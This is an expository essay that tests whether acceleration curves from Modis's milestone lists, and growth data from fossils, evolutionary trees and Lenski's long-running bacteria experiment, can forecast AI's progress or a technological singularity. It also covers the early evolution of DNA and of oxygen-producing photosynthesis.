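| 3 | Burial of the dead | 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Farming, first cities | 10,070 | 4,620 | 0.15 |
| 6 | Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 | 0.63 |
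| 7 | Classical thought, democracy | 2,536 | 1,121 | 0.38 |
| 8 | Zero and decimals | 1,415 | 928 | 0.83 |
| 9 | Renaissance, printing press | 487 | 287 | 0.31 |
| 10 | Industrial revolution | 200 | 103 | 0.36 |
| 11 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 97 | 46 | 0.45 |
| 12 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 1.00 |
| 13 | Internet, genome sequencing | 5 | 28 | 0.61 |
| 14 | AI, big data, social media | −23 (the year 2023) | unknown | |

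The gaps shrink from 400,000 years to 28 in twelve steps, which means that each gap is on average about 0.45 times the one before. If that ratio held, the next gap would last about 13 years and the next milestone would arrive around 2036. All later gaps together would come to

28 × 0.45 ÷ (1 − 0.45) ≈ 23 years

and the series would reach its limit in about 2046. That is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but the closeness means little, because the limit moves whenever someone adds an entry. Without AI on the list, the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.44 and a limit in 2031. Adding one milestone pushed the date back by fifteen years.

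Modis fits his bell curve to the same dates and gets a peak at milestone 13.71, between the Internet and AI. With importance set to one, the Internet's measured complexity is 1 ÷ 28, or 0.0357. The curve gives AI a complexity of 0.0363, which implies a gap of 27.5 years before the next milestone, in about 2050. The next four follow in 2085, 2142, 2251 and 2481.

The next milestone alone probably couldn't show which rule is right. Past gaps have been 0.15 to 1.00 times as long as the previous one, so a wait of 4 to 28 years would fit the record, and a milestone in 2050 would fall just inside that range. The milestone after next would better distinguish the rules, since it would come in about 2041 under the constant ratio and in 2085 under the bell curve.

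The data show no decline yet. The last four measured values are 0.0097, 0.0217, 0.0217 and 0.0357, and the most recent is the highest in the series. The fitted curve also puts AI above the Internet, so the decline appears only in the extrapolation. A lower value would require the next milestone to come more than 28 years after AI, which nobody can observe before 2051. There is some sign, however, that the gaps are shrinking more slowly. If each gap were 0.45 times the previous one, the 103-year gap would have been followed by gaps of 46, 21 and 9 years, but the actual gaps were 46, 46 and 28 years. The last two steps were therefore slow, though the series also has slow steps at writing and at the decimal system.

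Modis reports that his curve explains 98 per cent of the variation. On the scale he uses for this, the Internet's value is 14,000 times that of fire, so nearly all the variation comes from the last few points. He notes that the trend departs from a pure exponential only from the Renaissance onwards, so only five measured gaps determine the bend in a curve with three parameters.

Modis's bell curve is symmetrical in milestone number rather than in years, so the decline it forecasts is milder than it sounds. Modis dates three milestones to the twentieth century (1903, 1949 and 1995) and forecasts three for the twenty-first (2023, 2050 and 2085). Someone who accepts his curve could still expect this century to be as eventful as the last. Neither curve shows how fast AI itself will improve, because AI is a single milestone, dated 2023. A takeoff lasting one year would look the same as one lasting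 thirty, unless somebody counted its results as further milestones.

### What AI's arrival did to the forecasts

The two curves Modis first fitted, one exponential and one S-shaped, made clearly different predictions. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2020), an update with the same title as the original paper, reported that none of the milestones an exponential trend predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. The S-curve predicted one in about 2033. (The 2002 paper gave 2038 because it counted 38 years from 2000, while the later papers count from the Internet in 1995.) *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), first published in 2022, raised the number of missing milestones to five and found nothing in the previous 25 years comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

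After ChatGPT's release, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (Modis, 2023) counted AI as a milestone. AI had arrived 28 years after the Internet, whereas the exponential predicted a gap of 13 years and the S-curve 38. The S-curve was closer, missing by 10 years rather than about 15, and the exponential also predicted infinitely many more milestones by about 2022. This is evidence against the exponential Modis fitted in 2002, but not against every accelerating curve, because a new one fitted to the list with AI included reaches infinitely many milestones at a later date.

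The S-curve's error is worse than a miss of ten years suggests, because the curve ruled out any gap shorter than 38 years. The 2002 curve peaked at one milestone every 38 years, and the gaps were supposed to lengthen after that. By Modis's own count, the very next gap lasted 28 years.

When Modis refitted the curve, its peak moved from around 1990 to milestone 13.71, which corresponds to about 2015 if one interpolates between 1995 and 2023. The total complexity under the curve grew by about a third. Both times, the peak fell roughly ten years before Modis wrote, which tends to happen when someone fits a bell curve to a series that is still rising. Modis, however, considers the old and new results largely compatible, with the Internet coming slightly before the peak instead of at it.

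A more basic difficulty is that nobody fixed in advance what would count as a milestone. In the papers before 2023, AI was part of a possible cluster for 2033, together with robotics, nanotechnology, bioengineering and a human mission to Mars. Afterwards it became a milestone grouped only with big data and social media. Modis dates events by when society began to feel a significant impact, and by that rule social media should come well before 2023. A defender of the exponential could propose the smartphone for 2008. Someone who dated AI from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, would get a gap of 17 years, much closer to the 13 years predicted by the exponential than to the 38 predicted by the S-curve. A fair test would need a written rule for choosing and dating milestones, and judges who had not seen the forecasts.

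AI's complexity value is still unknown because, under Modis's formula, it depends on when the next milestone occurs. In 2023 he expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet, and by 2025 slightly more. His 2025 paper makes two fits, one to all 128 events and one to the 56 that at least two contributors mentioned. They give AI values of 0.0350 and 0.0363, compared with the Internet's 0.0357. If the next milestone came in 2030, AI's value would be 0.143, four times the Internet's, which would rule out the bell curve. If none came until 2060, AI's value would be 0.027, the first decline Modis has measured.

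### Memory and the straight line

Of the list-makers, Schmidhuber is the most open about the possible flaws in such lists. His list begins with modern humans spreading out of Africa, 512 lifetimes of 80 years before 2040, and halves the time remaining until 2040 at each step: the bow and arrow at 256 lifetimes, farming at 128, writing at 64, and so on to the personal computer and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. Every date fits to within about 10 per cent. He then advises readers to treat the list with some skepticism, because he was born in 1963, would like to see the final convergence, and shouldn't expect to live long past 2040.

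Schmidhuber also imagines a historian in 1525 looking back at the printing press in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, and if the halving continued, the dates would converge in about 1540. He suspects that people and history books give equal space to each doubling of distance into the past, so that the period between two and four lifetimes ago gets as much space as the period between four and eight. If so, important events will always seem to come faster as they approach the writer's own time.

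A small calculation shows how such a habit produces the straight line. Suppose that one major event has happened every year since the beginning of time, with no acceleration at all. A list-maker keeps each event with a probability of 2 divided by its age in years. Among events about 100 years old, one in 50 survives, so the surviving entries are about 50 years apart. At 10,000 years, one in 5,000 survives and the entries are 5,000 years apart. At a million years they are 500,000 years apart. The typical gap is always half the age, and taking logarithms gives

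log(gap) = log(age) − log(2)

This relationship is a straight line with a slope of one on a log-log plot. The corresponding rate is 2 ÷ age, which is almost exactly Korotayev's equation, except that the limit is the date the list was written.

The excellent fit is also less impressive than it looks. A gap between two past events can't be longer than the age of the older one. If a list has a few entries for every factor of ten in age, the gaps can't be very much shorter either. In the table above, with ages counted back from 2023, every gap before the last is between 38 and 75 per cent of the age of the event that opens it. The ratios between successive gaps vary irregularly from 0.15 to 1.00, but that scatter is barely visible on a chart covering ages from 74 to 700,000 years, and even less visible on one covering ten billion years.

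Modis's buckets strengthen the effect. They get longer further back in time and each supplies one milestone, so older milestones will tend to be further apart regardless of which events are chosen. The format of Sagan's calendar has the opposite effect. One second of his year stands for about 475 years, and his last eleven entries, from the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the present, are 400 to 500 years apart, so on their own they show no acceleration. Modis noticed this and concluded that Sagan was filling in his time slots one by one.

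Modis himself raised the memory objection in 2012, after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. In his 2025 paper, he replies that a handful of the most important events should still be remembered. He adds that his forecasts depend heavily on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too recent for anyone to have forgotten an event that important.

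This deals with forgetting, but not with lumping several events into one milestone. His sixth milestone combines the wheel, writing, bronze, the Giza pyramid and Hammurabi's laws, which are spread over more than a thousand years, while the Internet and AI have separate entries although they are only 28 years apart. A historian in the year 4000 might well group the transistor, the Internet and AI under "computers", which would remove the last two measured gaps and the evidence for a peak.

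Chronicles and encyclopaedias from earlier centuries could help to show whether the acceleration is real or comes from memory. A list compiled in 1525 to the same standards as a modern one should point to roughly the same limit if the acceleration is real, but to the sixteenth century if it comes from memory. Memory may not explain all of the acceleration, since estimates of world population also show accelerating growth over the past few thousand years and don't depend on which events people find memorable.

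### Equal importance and unlike events

The assumption that all milestones matter equally has odd results. It implies that the Internet adds 14,000 times as much complexity as fire, and more than a third of everything added since fire. It also makes the value of any invention depend on how soon somebody makes the next one. Modis calls the assumption a simplification but defends it by saying that he chose only events transformative enough to reshape everything after them. In the 2002 paper he argued that the most important events have a large average importance and that the differences between them are small by comparison.

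The position of the peak is sensitive to small differences in the importance assigned to milestones. Suppose the Internet mattered half as much as nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor together, which is a plausible view. Its complexity would then be 0.018 instead of 0.036, lower than the 0.022 of the previous milestone, and the decline would already have begun. If it mattered twice as much as those three together, the curve would be climbing more steeply than ever. The method provides no way to tell which assumption is right.

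Critics also object to fitting one curve to the formation of galaxies, the invention of sex by microorganisms and the discovery of zero. Modis replies that leaving out the earliest entries barely changes the fit, because their complexity is so small. This is true, but it means that the billions of years before humans have almost no effect on where the curve peaks. The forecast comes from a few dates since the printing press, although the long record makes the curve look like a law of nature.

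Modis does offer a physical reason to expect complexity to peak at some point. When someone pours cream into coffee, the liquid is easy to describe at first, when the cream is on top, and at the end, when the mixture is uniform. In between, it is full of swirls and hard to describe. Entropy, roughly the amount of disorder, rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis proposes that complexity follows the rate at which entropy grows, though he accepts that this can't hold rigorously in every case. The argument applies to a closed system such as the cup, but human society takes in energy from outside, and Modis himself describes the world of his milestones as an open system. Even for the cup, we can't predict from the principle alone when complexity will peak, so it gives no reason to place the peak of human complexity in this century.

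The 2002 paper also describes a finer pattern, which has attracted less attention than the overall curve. Modis's milestones alternate between clusters and stretches of roughly even spacing. He identified seven bursts of acceleration, centred on star formation, multicellular life, stone tools, the control of fire, rock art, writing and the steam engine. He drew their S-curves by eye because each had too few points to fit. Between about 800 million and 20 million years ago he found no acceleration, only comparable events at a fairly constant rate, and he counted the Cambrian explosion as one of them. Most accounts of life's history treat it as one of the great bursts. Modis's list can't settle whether it was, because it gives the explosion a single date, but fossils can show how quickly the new animals appeared.

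## Fossils, evolutionary trees and laboratory evolution

Palaeontologists can measure change directly by comparing the same feature in fossils of one kind of animal from successive layers of rock. This shows how long the feature stays the same and how quickly it changes. For a century after Darwin, most palaeontologists expected one species to change slowly and evenly into the next, and they attributed any jumps to missing layers. Eldredge and Gould argued in *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972) that many of the jumps are real.

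### Punctuated equilibrium

Their argument started from living animals. Most biologists by then thought that a new species forms when a small group is cut off at the edge of its parent species' range. A small group can adapt to local conditions quickly, while a large, widespread population mostly stays the same. Because the change happens in a small area over a short time, fossil hunters almost never find it. The new species usually appears in the fossil record only after it has formed and begun to spread. Eldredge and Gould therefore expected each species to show a long period of little change, or stasis, with most change occurring when lineages split.

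Eldredge's example was *Phacops rana*, a trilobite with eye lenses in vertical rows that lived in North America a little under 400 million years ago. In the shallow sea that covered the continent's interior, the animals had 18 rows for a long time, then 17, then 15, with no intermediate forms. But in rocks from the sea's eastern margin, in what is now New York, Eldredge found an early sample in which some animals had 18 rows, some had a shrunken first row and a few had lost it. The 17-row form then lived on in the east, largely unchanged, while the 18-row form persisted in the interior. The 17-row form replaced the older one there only after the interior seas had withdrawn. A second mixed population in New York marks the next reduction. On this reading, the jumps in the interior record the migration of forms that had evolved elsewhere.

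Gould studied Bermudian land snails from the last 300,000 years and concluded that a form which kept its juvenile shell shape into adulthood had branched off the main stock four separate times. Arranged by age, three of these offshoots look like one lineage changing gradually when measured by the shell's opening. A second measurement does not fit this interpretation, because within two of the three forms it changes in the opposite direction to the supposed trend.

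Two good cases don't establish a rule, and Eldredge and Gould admitted that neither view had much hard evidence and that fossils alone couldn't settle the matter. *Why the punctuational model of evolution is valid* cites several later studies, each measuring many features at once, that found little or no gradual change in huge numbers of fossil lineages. The paper is partisan, but fossils can test stasis better than they can test the rest of the theory.

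Gradualists accept much of the pattern but dispute what it means. *All you need to know about Punctuated Equilibrium (almost)* distinguishes change by small steps from change at a slow, even speed. Darwin needed only the small steps. Suppose a species lasts five million years and takes its new form in the first 50,000, or 1 per cent of its lifetime. In many rock sequences that change would look instantaneous. Yet an animal that breeds once a year has 50,000 generations in that time. Its shell could grow 20 per cent longer with an average change of less than a thousandth of a per cent per generation, which nobody watching the living animals would notice.

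Circularity is also a problem. Palaeontologists recognise a new fossil species by its new shape, so shape and species will seem to change together whether or not they did. Some living species look alike but can't interbreed, which shows that a lineage can split without any visible change, and palaeontologists would miss such splits in fossils.

### The Cambrian explosion

The Cambrian period began about 539 million years ago. Older rocks contain simple burrows, as well as soft-bodied organisms from about 575 million years ago onwards. Trilobites appear about 521 million years ago, and the Chengjiang fossils from southern China, about 518 million years old, already include many of the main groups of living animals. Measured from the start of the period to the Chengjiang fossils, the Cambrian explosion lasted roughly 20 million years, or about half a per cent of the history of life. Starting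 from the first soft-bodied fossils instead gives nearly 60 million years, and starting from the trilobites gives about three million. Estimates from the DNA of living animals place many of the splits between groups before the Cambrian. If they are right, the explosion was partly a burst of large bodies and hard shells in lineages that already existed.

The burst was in the number of body plans. Biologists sort animals into phyla, each with its own basic plan (arthropods, molluscs, chordates), and divide phyla into classes, orders, families, genera and species. Most phyla with a good fossil record appear by the end of the Cambrian, when there were still few species. Early echinoderms, the phylum of starfish and sea urchins, came in many designs with few species each. Eldredge and Gould counted 21 classes by the Ordovician, the period after the Cambrian, and eight classes in the catalogue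 they used had five or fewer known genera. Only five of the 21 survived the Devonian, and living echinoderms have many species in each of a few designs.

Researchers have proposed several triggers for the Cambrian explosion. Oxygen in the sea may have risen enough to support large, active bodies. The first predators may have started an arms race that favoured shells, eyes and speed. Burrowing animals stirred up the sea floor and changed the conditions for everything living on it. Animals may also have needed to evolve the genes that control body layout before selection could rearrange their parts. These explanations are hard to test because they can all be true together and the explosion happened only once.

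The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski doubted that the Cambrian explosion needed a trigger. His paper *A kinetic model of Phanerozoic taxonomic diversity I* (1978) found that the number of animal orders grew roughly exponentially across the boundary into the Cambrian. Steady doubling looks explosive on an ordinary chart even when nothing special happens, because the latest doubling always adds half of the total. This explains the shape of the curve, but not why animals appeared when they did or why they stopped producing new phyla.

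One explanation for the stop is that the first animals filled the available ecological niches, and newcomers with clumsy designs couldn't compete. Steven Stanley, a palaeontologist who rejects Sepkoski's models, disputes this in *An Exponential Pattern for Diversification of Marine Animal Taxa*. He points out that existing groups kept producing new genera at an undiminished rate. If competition couldn't hold back another kind of clam, it should have been even less able to hold back an animal unlike anything else in the sea. He thinks it more likely that the gene networks controlling early development had become so interdependent that a mutation large enough to produce a new body plan would wreck the embryo.

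Part of the stop may come from how biologists classify animals. Rank depends heavily on how early a group branched off, so nothing that evolved recently can be a phylum, however strange it is. Bats and whales live and move very differently, but both belong to the class of mammals because their common ancestor was a mammal. A taxonomist working in the Cambrian would have seen the first arthropods and the first molluscs as small, rather similar animals, and might have put them in neighbouring families. The count of phyla, like the lists of milestones, depends on who compiles it and when. Classification can't explain the whole stop, though, because the early echinoderm classes really do differ in basic construction.

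### Did the diversity of life level off?

Sepkoski's model of orders predicts an S-curve. As the sea fills up, each group should produce new groups less often and die out more often, until the two rates balance. *A kinetic model of Phanerozoic taxonomic diversity II* (1979) uses a finer count, of families, and finds two S-curves in a row. The number of families rose through the Cambrian explosion and flattened in the middle and late Cambrian. It then tripled in 50 million years during the Ordovician and stayed near its new level for almost 200 million years, apart from several extinctions. A single S-curve fitted to the Cambrian data would have underestimated that later level by a factor of three.

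By the third paper, Sepkoski, in *A kinetic model of Phanerozoic taxonomic diversity. III* (1984), had three S-curves, one for each of three sets of animals that dominated the sea in turn. He named them the Cambrian, Paleozoic and Modern faunas; trilobites belong to the first. They share one sea, so the total number of families slows each of them. For the first fauna,

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)/K₁)

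where N₁ is its number of families, r₁ its initial growth rate and K₁ its own ceiling. The other two follow the same rule with their own r and K. Suppose K₁ is 400 and the three faunas together reach 600. The bracket is then −0.5, and the first fauna shrinks at half the rate at which it once grew. A fauna with a higher ceiling thus pushes out one with a lower ceiling, even if it starts later and grows more slowly. Sepkoski added mass extinctions as temporary shocks, and the result follows the record of families well.

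The model has many adjustable parameters, however, and Stanley criticized how Sepkoski set them. Sepkoski chose the growth rates that gave the best fit, with the Modern fauna growing at 21 per cent of the Paleozoic fauna's rate. Stanley estimated about 65 per cent from the fossils, and with that figure the Modern fauna takes over far too early. The ceilings have even less support. For the Modern fauna, Sepkoski used the number of families at the end of the record, although that number had been rising for millions of years and showed no sign of levelling off.

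Counting families may also hide growth that shows up when counting genera. A family survives as long as one of its species does, so extinctions barely reduce the count. When Stanley plotted genera, the long plateau became a series of rises cut short by mass extinctions. He also tested the S-curve directly. If crowding slows growth, the percentage growth rate should fall as the total rises. He found no such fall in the Paleozoic era, leaving out mass extinctions and the recoveries after them. The Modern fauna grew at about 1.1 per cent per million years in both the Paleozoic and the Mesozoic, a rate that doubles the total about every 63 million years. In a longer memoir, *An Analysis of the History of Marine Animal Diversity*, Stanley concludes that marine genera will go on increasing exponentially far into the future unless some disruption stops them.

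Both men relied on raw counts, which favour periods whose rocks people have searched more. The standard correction is to compare equal samples. Suppose one period has yielded 100,000 fossils from 1,000 genera, and another 10,000 fossils from 600. An analyst repeatedly draws 10,000 fossils at random from the larger collection and averages the number of genera found. If the average is about 600, the two periods were probably equally diverse. *Trophic and tectonic limits to the global increase of marine invertebrate diversity* explains that fixed quotas tend to miss rare groups, which can flatten a real peak. A newer method keeps coverage equal instead, so that each sample represents the same share of its period's animals.

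The correction removes much of the growth. In Stanley's uncorrected data, the number of genera rises about 3.5-fold, from about 1,300 at its Paleozoic high to about 4,500 in the last few million years. Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008), in *Phanerozoic trends in the global diversity of marine invertebrates*, used records of 3.5 million specimens and found a modest rise, with no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago. They estimated that diversity in the Neogene, which began 23 million years ago, was less than twice that of the mid-Paleozoic.

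Repeated mass extinctions can keep total diversity flat even when diversity in nearly every region is still growing quickly, so the fairly narrow range of marine diversity over 400 million years is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it seems. Cermeño, García-Comas and colleagues (2022), in *Post-extinction recovery of the Phanerozoic oceans and biodiversity hotspots*, simulated diversity region by region on a map of drifting continents, once with low ceilings and once with purely exponential growth. After they imposed the known mass extinctions, both versions produced global curves of similar shape, although the swings differed in size. In the version they calibrated to the fossils, less than 2 per cent of the area of shallow seas ever passed half its ceiling. When they left out one extinction, late in the Devonian, diversity before the end of the Permian was two to three times as high.

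That calibration is also limited by the difficulty of estimating a ceiling from early data. As Cermeño and colleagues raised the ceilings in their model, its match with the fossils improved and then, for two of the three fossil records they used, stopped changing. The fossils rule out low ceilings but hardly distinguish high ones from very high ones.

Land vertebrates provide the best evidence that diversity has a limit, and also that the limit can move. Close, Benson and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling for the species-area effect supports constrained long-term Mesozoic terrestrial vertebrate diversification*, compared regions of equal size, because larger areas hold more species. They found no significant rise in the number of species of non-flying land vertebrates from the Late Triassic to the extinction that killed the large dinosaurs, well over 100 million years later. Soon after the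 extinction, the number abruptly tripled, even though most forecasters would have taken such a long plateau for a fixed limit.

### Change at the forks of evolutionary trees

Punctuated equilibrium also makes a prediction about evolutionary trees, the diagrams that show which species share which ancestors. If change happens mainly when lineages split, the amount of change on a branch should depend on the number of splits along it and hardly at all on its length in years. Jordan Douglas and his colleagues built a statistical model to measure how much change comes from splits and how much builds up over time in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life* (2025). They call a burst of change at a split "saltative branching".

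A made-up example with two branches shows how the separation works. One branch lasted 5 million years and has 22 changes, and the other lasted 50 million and has 40. The extra 45 million years added 18 changes, which suggests a gradual rate of 0.4 per million years. At that rate, gradual change accounts for 2 changes on the short branch and 20 on the long one. Both branches have 20 left over despite their different lengths, and the model assigns these to the fork as a "spike". Forks would then account for 40 of the 62 changes, or 65 per cent. The real model estimates the shape of the tree, the dates and the size of each spike together, over many branches.

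Extinct lineages complicate this, because a branch that looks unbroken may have split several times, with all but one offshoot dying out and leaving no trace in the data. The model allows for these hidden forks, which the team calls stubs, and allows a spike at each one. This is realistic, but a long branch has room for more stubs, so the model may count some change that looks gradual as a series of unseen bursts. The result then depends on the model's estimate of how many lineages have vanished.

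According to Quanta Magazine's *The Sudden Surges That Forge Evolutionary Trees*, the team tried the model on more than a dozen data sets. The most striking result came from cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses. Using body features of 27 living and 52 fossil species, the model placed 99 per cent of the change over some 500 million years at forks in the tree. For a family of enzymes, about 4 billion years old, that cells need to read the genetic code, including spikes in the model reduced the gradual change in the family tree by 30 per cent. For the Indo-European languages, the results again supported bursts at forks and dated the start of the family's spread to around 6000 BCE.

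The figure of 99 per cent for the share of change at forks may be too high, because zoologists who compile such tables pick features that distinguish one species from another and may pass over those that drift within a species. Gene Hunt, a palaeontologist at the Smithsonian who wasn't involved, told Quanta Magazine that there are probably hundreds of fossil data sets still to try. The biologist Mark Pagel, who also wasn't involved, regards the bursts as very rapid adaptation by ordinary natural selection, a view close to the gradualists' original position.

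The model also treats each burst as instantaneous at the fork, though the real change might have taken a century or 100,000 years. Even if every lineage changes in bursts, the group's total change can rise almost smoothly. For example, if 1,000 lineages each split once every five million years, a fork occurs somewhere in the group about every 5,000 years.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Unlike the evolution recorded in fossils, bacterial evolution can be rerun in the laboratory. In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from one ancestor, and the experiment is still going. Every day a researcher moves a hundredth of each culture into a fresh flask with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then run out of food. Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample, which it can later revive.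 To measure fitness, researchers grow evolved bacteria in a flask with a reference strain and divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the reference strain's.

Fitness rose fast at first and then more slowly, which is what one would expect if the bacteria were approaching the best possible design for their flask. Lenski's team compared two equations for the average, with t in generations. One is a saturating curve with a ceiling of about 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness:

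w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

(The team calls this curve hyperbolic, but it is unrelated to hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity.) The other is a power law with no ceiling:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

| Generation | Saturating curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

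The power law and the saturating curve stay within 4 per cent of each other from generation 2,000 to generation 40,000, so a good fit to either is weak evidence for it. When the team fitted both equations to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later gains accurately, while the saturating curve consistently underestimated them. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then reported more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. The saturating curve predicted a fitness gain of 1.3 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000, and the power law predicted 3.9 per cent. The bacteria gained 5.1 per cent.

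This is the cleanest biological evidence on whether slowing growth must be near a ceiling, because the conditions never changed, the populations evolved separately, and the forecast came before the data. It also shows that growth without a ceiling can still be extremely slow. Under the power law, fitness would not reach double its generation-60,000 level until about generation 89 million, some 37,000 years after the start. In the rule dA/dt = kA^r, the exponent r is about −9.5, so growth slows steeply as fitness rises.

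Lenski's team explains the slowdown in two ways. The bacteria in these flasks don't exchange genes, so two lineages with different useful mutations compete, and one of the mutations is usually lost. A given mutation also tends to help less in bacteria that are already fitter. Wiser (2015) found the same power law in a similar experiment on self-copying computer programs, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the details of *E. coli*. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that very different models, including some in which mutations don't affect one another's value, all produce fitness curves that slow down in much the same way, so the cause can't be identified from the curve alone.

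The flasks contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, bacteria in only one population began to grow on it, and that population soon became several times larger. A stretch of DNA had been copied into a new position, where a switch that works in oxygen turned on the gene for bringing citrate into the cell. This mutation helped only a little at first, but later ones increased the benefit.

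Lenski's group used the frozen samples to find out whether this was pure luck. They restarted the population from many points in its past, and the ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations that had no visible connection to citrate had apparently made the step easier. So the burst followed a long preparation that the fitness curve didn't show. The wait also depended on the set-up. When other researchers kept *E. coli* for long periods with little to eat except citrate, the bacteria evolved the ability within about 100 generations.

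Lenski and colleagues had to leave the citrate-eating population out of their test of the power law, because the standard competition doesn't work for bacteria that can use a second food. The power law describes steady improvement at one task. It doesn't describe the largest single change in the experiment, which was bacteria gaining the ability to eat citrate.

### Why none of these is a measure of capability

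Counts of fossil genera don't measure how much any animal can do. This makes the Cambrian explosion a weak precedent for a fast AI takeoff, and the flattening of marine diversity a weak precedent for a ceiling. A sea with 4,000 genera of snails and worms is more diverse than one with 1,000 genera that include squid, but its inhabitants aren't more capable. Counts of genera also fall in a mass extinction, even if every survivor is as able as before.

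Total trait change counts losses and gains equally. A cave fish that loses its eyes adds as much to the total as its ancestors did when they gained them, so the 99 per cent figure for cephalopods would be the same if the animals had become simpler at every fork. Fitness is the closest of these measures to capability because it measures success, but only in one environment. Lenski's bacteria became much better at living on small amounts of glucose, but within the first few thousand generations all twelve populations lost the ability to grow on another sugar, ribose.

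Human intelligence, the biological change most often compared with AI, hardly registers on any of these scales. The appearance of *Homo sapiens* added no new genus or higher group, and its skeleton differs from those of its close relatives about as much as expected between neighbouring species. A palaeontologist who plotted only these measures would find nothing unusual about the last 300,000 years until the extinctions began.

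## The timing of rare transitions: DNA and photosynthesis

The origins of DNA and photosynthesis appear on many lists of milestones, but both happened among microbes that left few or no fossils. Biochemists can reconstruct much of how these changes happened, but their speed is much harder to determine. Popular accounts still often describe each as a breakthrough followed by a burst of change and then a plateau.

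### From RNA to DNA

Many biologists think that early life stored its genes in RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and that some RNA molecules also acted as enzymes. To switch to DNA, organisms needed DNA's building blocks and an enzyme to copy RNA genes into DNA.

Living cells have only one way to make DNA's building blocks from scratch: removing an oxygen atom from the building blocks of RNA. *The Origin and Evolution of Ribonucleotide Reduction* (Lundin, Berggren and colleagues, 2015) explains that this reaction is so difficult that an RNA enzyme probably couldn't carry it out. DNA therefore probably came after proteins, unless early cells used an easier route that later disappeared. Copying RNA into DNA looks easier. *A reverse transcriptase ribozyme* (Samanta and Joyce, 2017) reports that an RNA enzyme evolved in the laboratory to copy RNA could also build strands of DNA up to 32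 letters long.

DNA is more stable than RNA, and the enzymes that now copy it correct most of their own mistakes. This matters because a long genome needs accurate copying. Suppose an enzyme gets one letter in 1,000 wrong. It copies a genome of 1,000 letters perfectly about 37 per cent of the time, but a genome of 10,000 letters only about once in 22,000 attempts. If a perfect genome leaves fewer than one perfect copy on average, mistakes pile up until the lineage loses the information. The longest genome that can survive is roughly

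maximum length = ln(s) ÷ u

where u is the error rate per letter and s is how many times as many copies the perfect version leaves as its faulty rivals. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets the genome grow tenfold. *Genome Evolution from Random Ligation of RNAs of Autocatalytic Sets* suggests that length and accuracy may have increased together. Today the RNA genomes of viruses reach some tens of thousands of letters, while the DNA of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million.

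But DNA's first advantage may not have been that it allowed longer genomes. *Natural History of DNA-Dependent DNA Polymerases* points out that enzymes that copy RNA into DNA can't correct errors, so accuracy improved only with later enzymes. *Viruses and cells intertwined since the dawn of evolution* describes one hypothesis, that viruses adopted DNA first because it protected their genes from enzymes that cells used to destroy RNA, and that cells then acquired DNA from viruses.

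No fossil preserves DNA from this period, so biologists infer DNA's age from living organisms. All cells use DNA, which suggests that their common ancestor did too. But the main DNA-copying enzymes of bacteria are unrelated to those of the other main branch of life, which includes our cells. *The Case for an Early Biological Origin of DNA* acknowledges that this could mean DNA copying evolved after the two branches split. Even if it did, DNA should be at least as old as the last common ancestor of bacteria, which *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* places between 4.0 and 3.5 billion years ago. The oceans formed about 4.4 to 4.2 billion years ago, so the possible range for DNA's origin spans up to 900 million years.

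The switch to DNA might have taken anywhere from a thousand years to a hundred million. Nobody has a series of genome lengths from before, during and after it, so the claim that it brought a burst of growth and then saturation is conjecture.

### Oxygen and the long delay

Photosynthesis needs a source of electrons. The earliest photosynthetic microbes took them from substances such as hydrogen or sulphide, which are common only in some places. The ancestors of cyanobacteria evolved a protein complex that takes electrons from water and releases oxygen as waste. *Timing the Evolutionary Advent of Cyanobacteria and the Later Great Oxidation Event* explains that this freed photosynthesis from depending on local supplies of those substances.

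Oxygen became a lasting part of the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, during the Great Oxidation. The evidence is a pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms only when the air contains almost no oxygen. According to *Dating phototrophic microbial lineages with reticulate gene histories*, the pattern disappears from rocks about 2.4 to 2.3 billion years old, when oxygen rose above roughly a hundred-thousandth of its present level. The isotopes date the rise of oxygen in the air, but microbes could have been producing it long before then.

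To date the microbes, biologists use molecular clocks, which convert genetic differences between living species into time and are calibrated with fossils. In *The Archean origin of oxygenic photosynthesis and extant cyanobacterial lineages*, Fournier, Moore and colleagues (2021) also used 34 cases in which a gene had jumped between distant groups of bacteria. The donor group must have existed before it could pass on the gene, so the team could reject family trees that broke this order. They dated the last common ancestor of living cyanobacteria to about 2.9 billion years ago and concluded that oxygen production began at least 360 million years before the Great Oxidation. *Time-resolved comparative molecular evolution of oxygenic photosynthesis* notes that this ancestor already had the water-splitting complex in nearly its modern form, so oxygenic photosynthesis is older still by an unknown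 amount.

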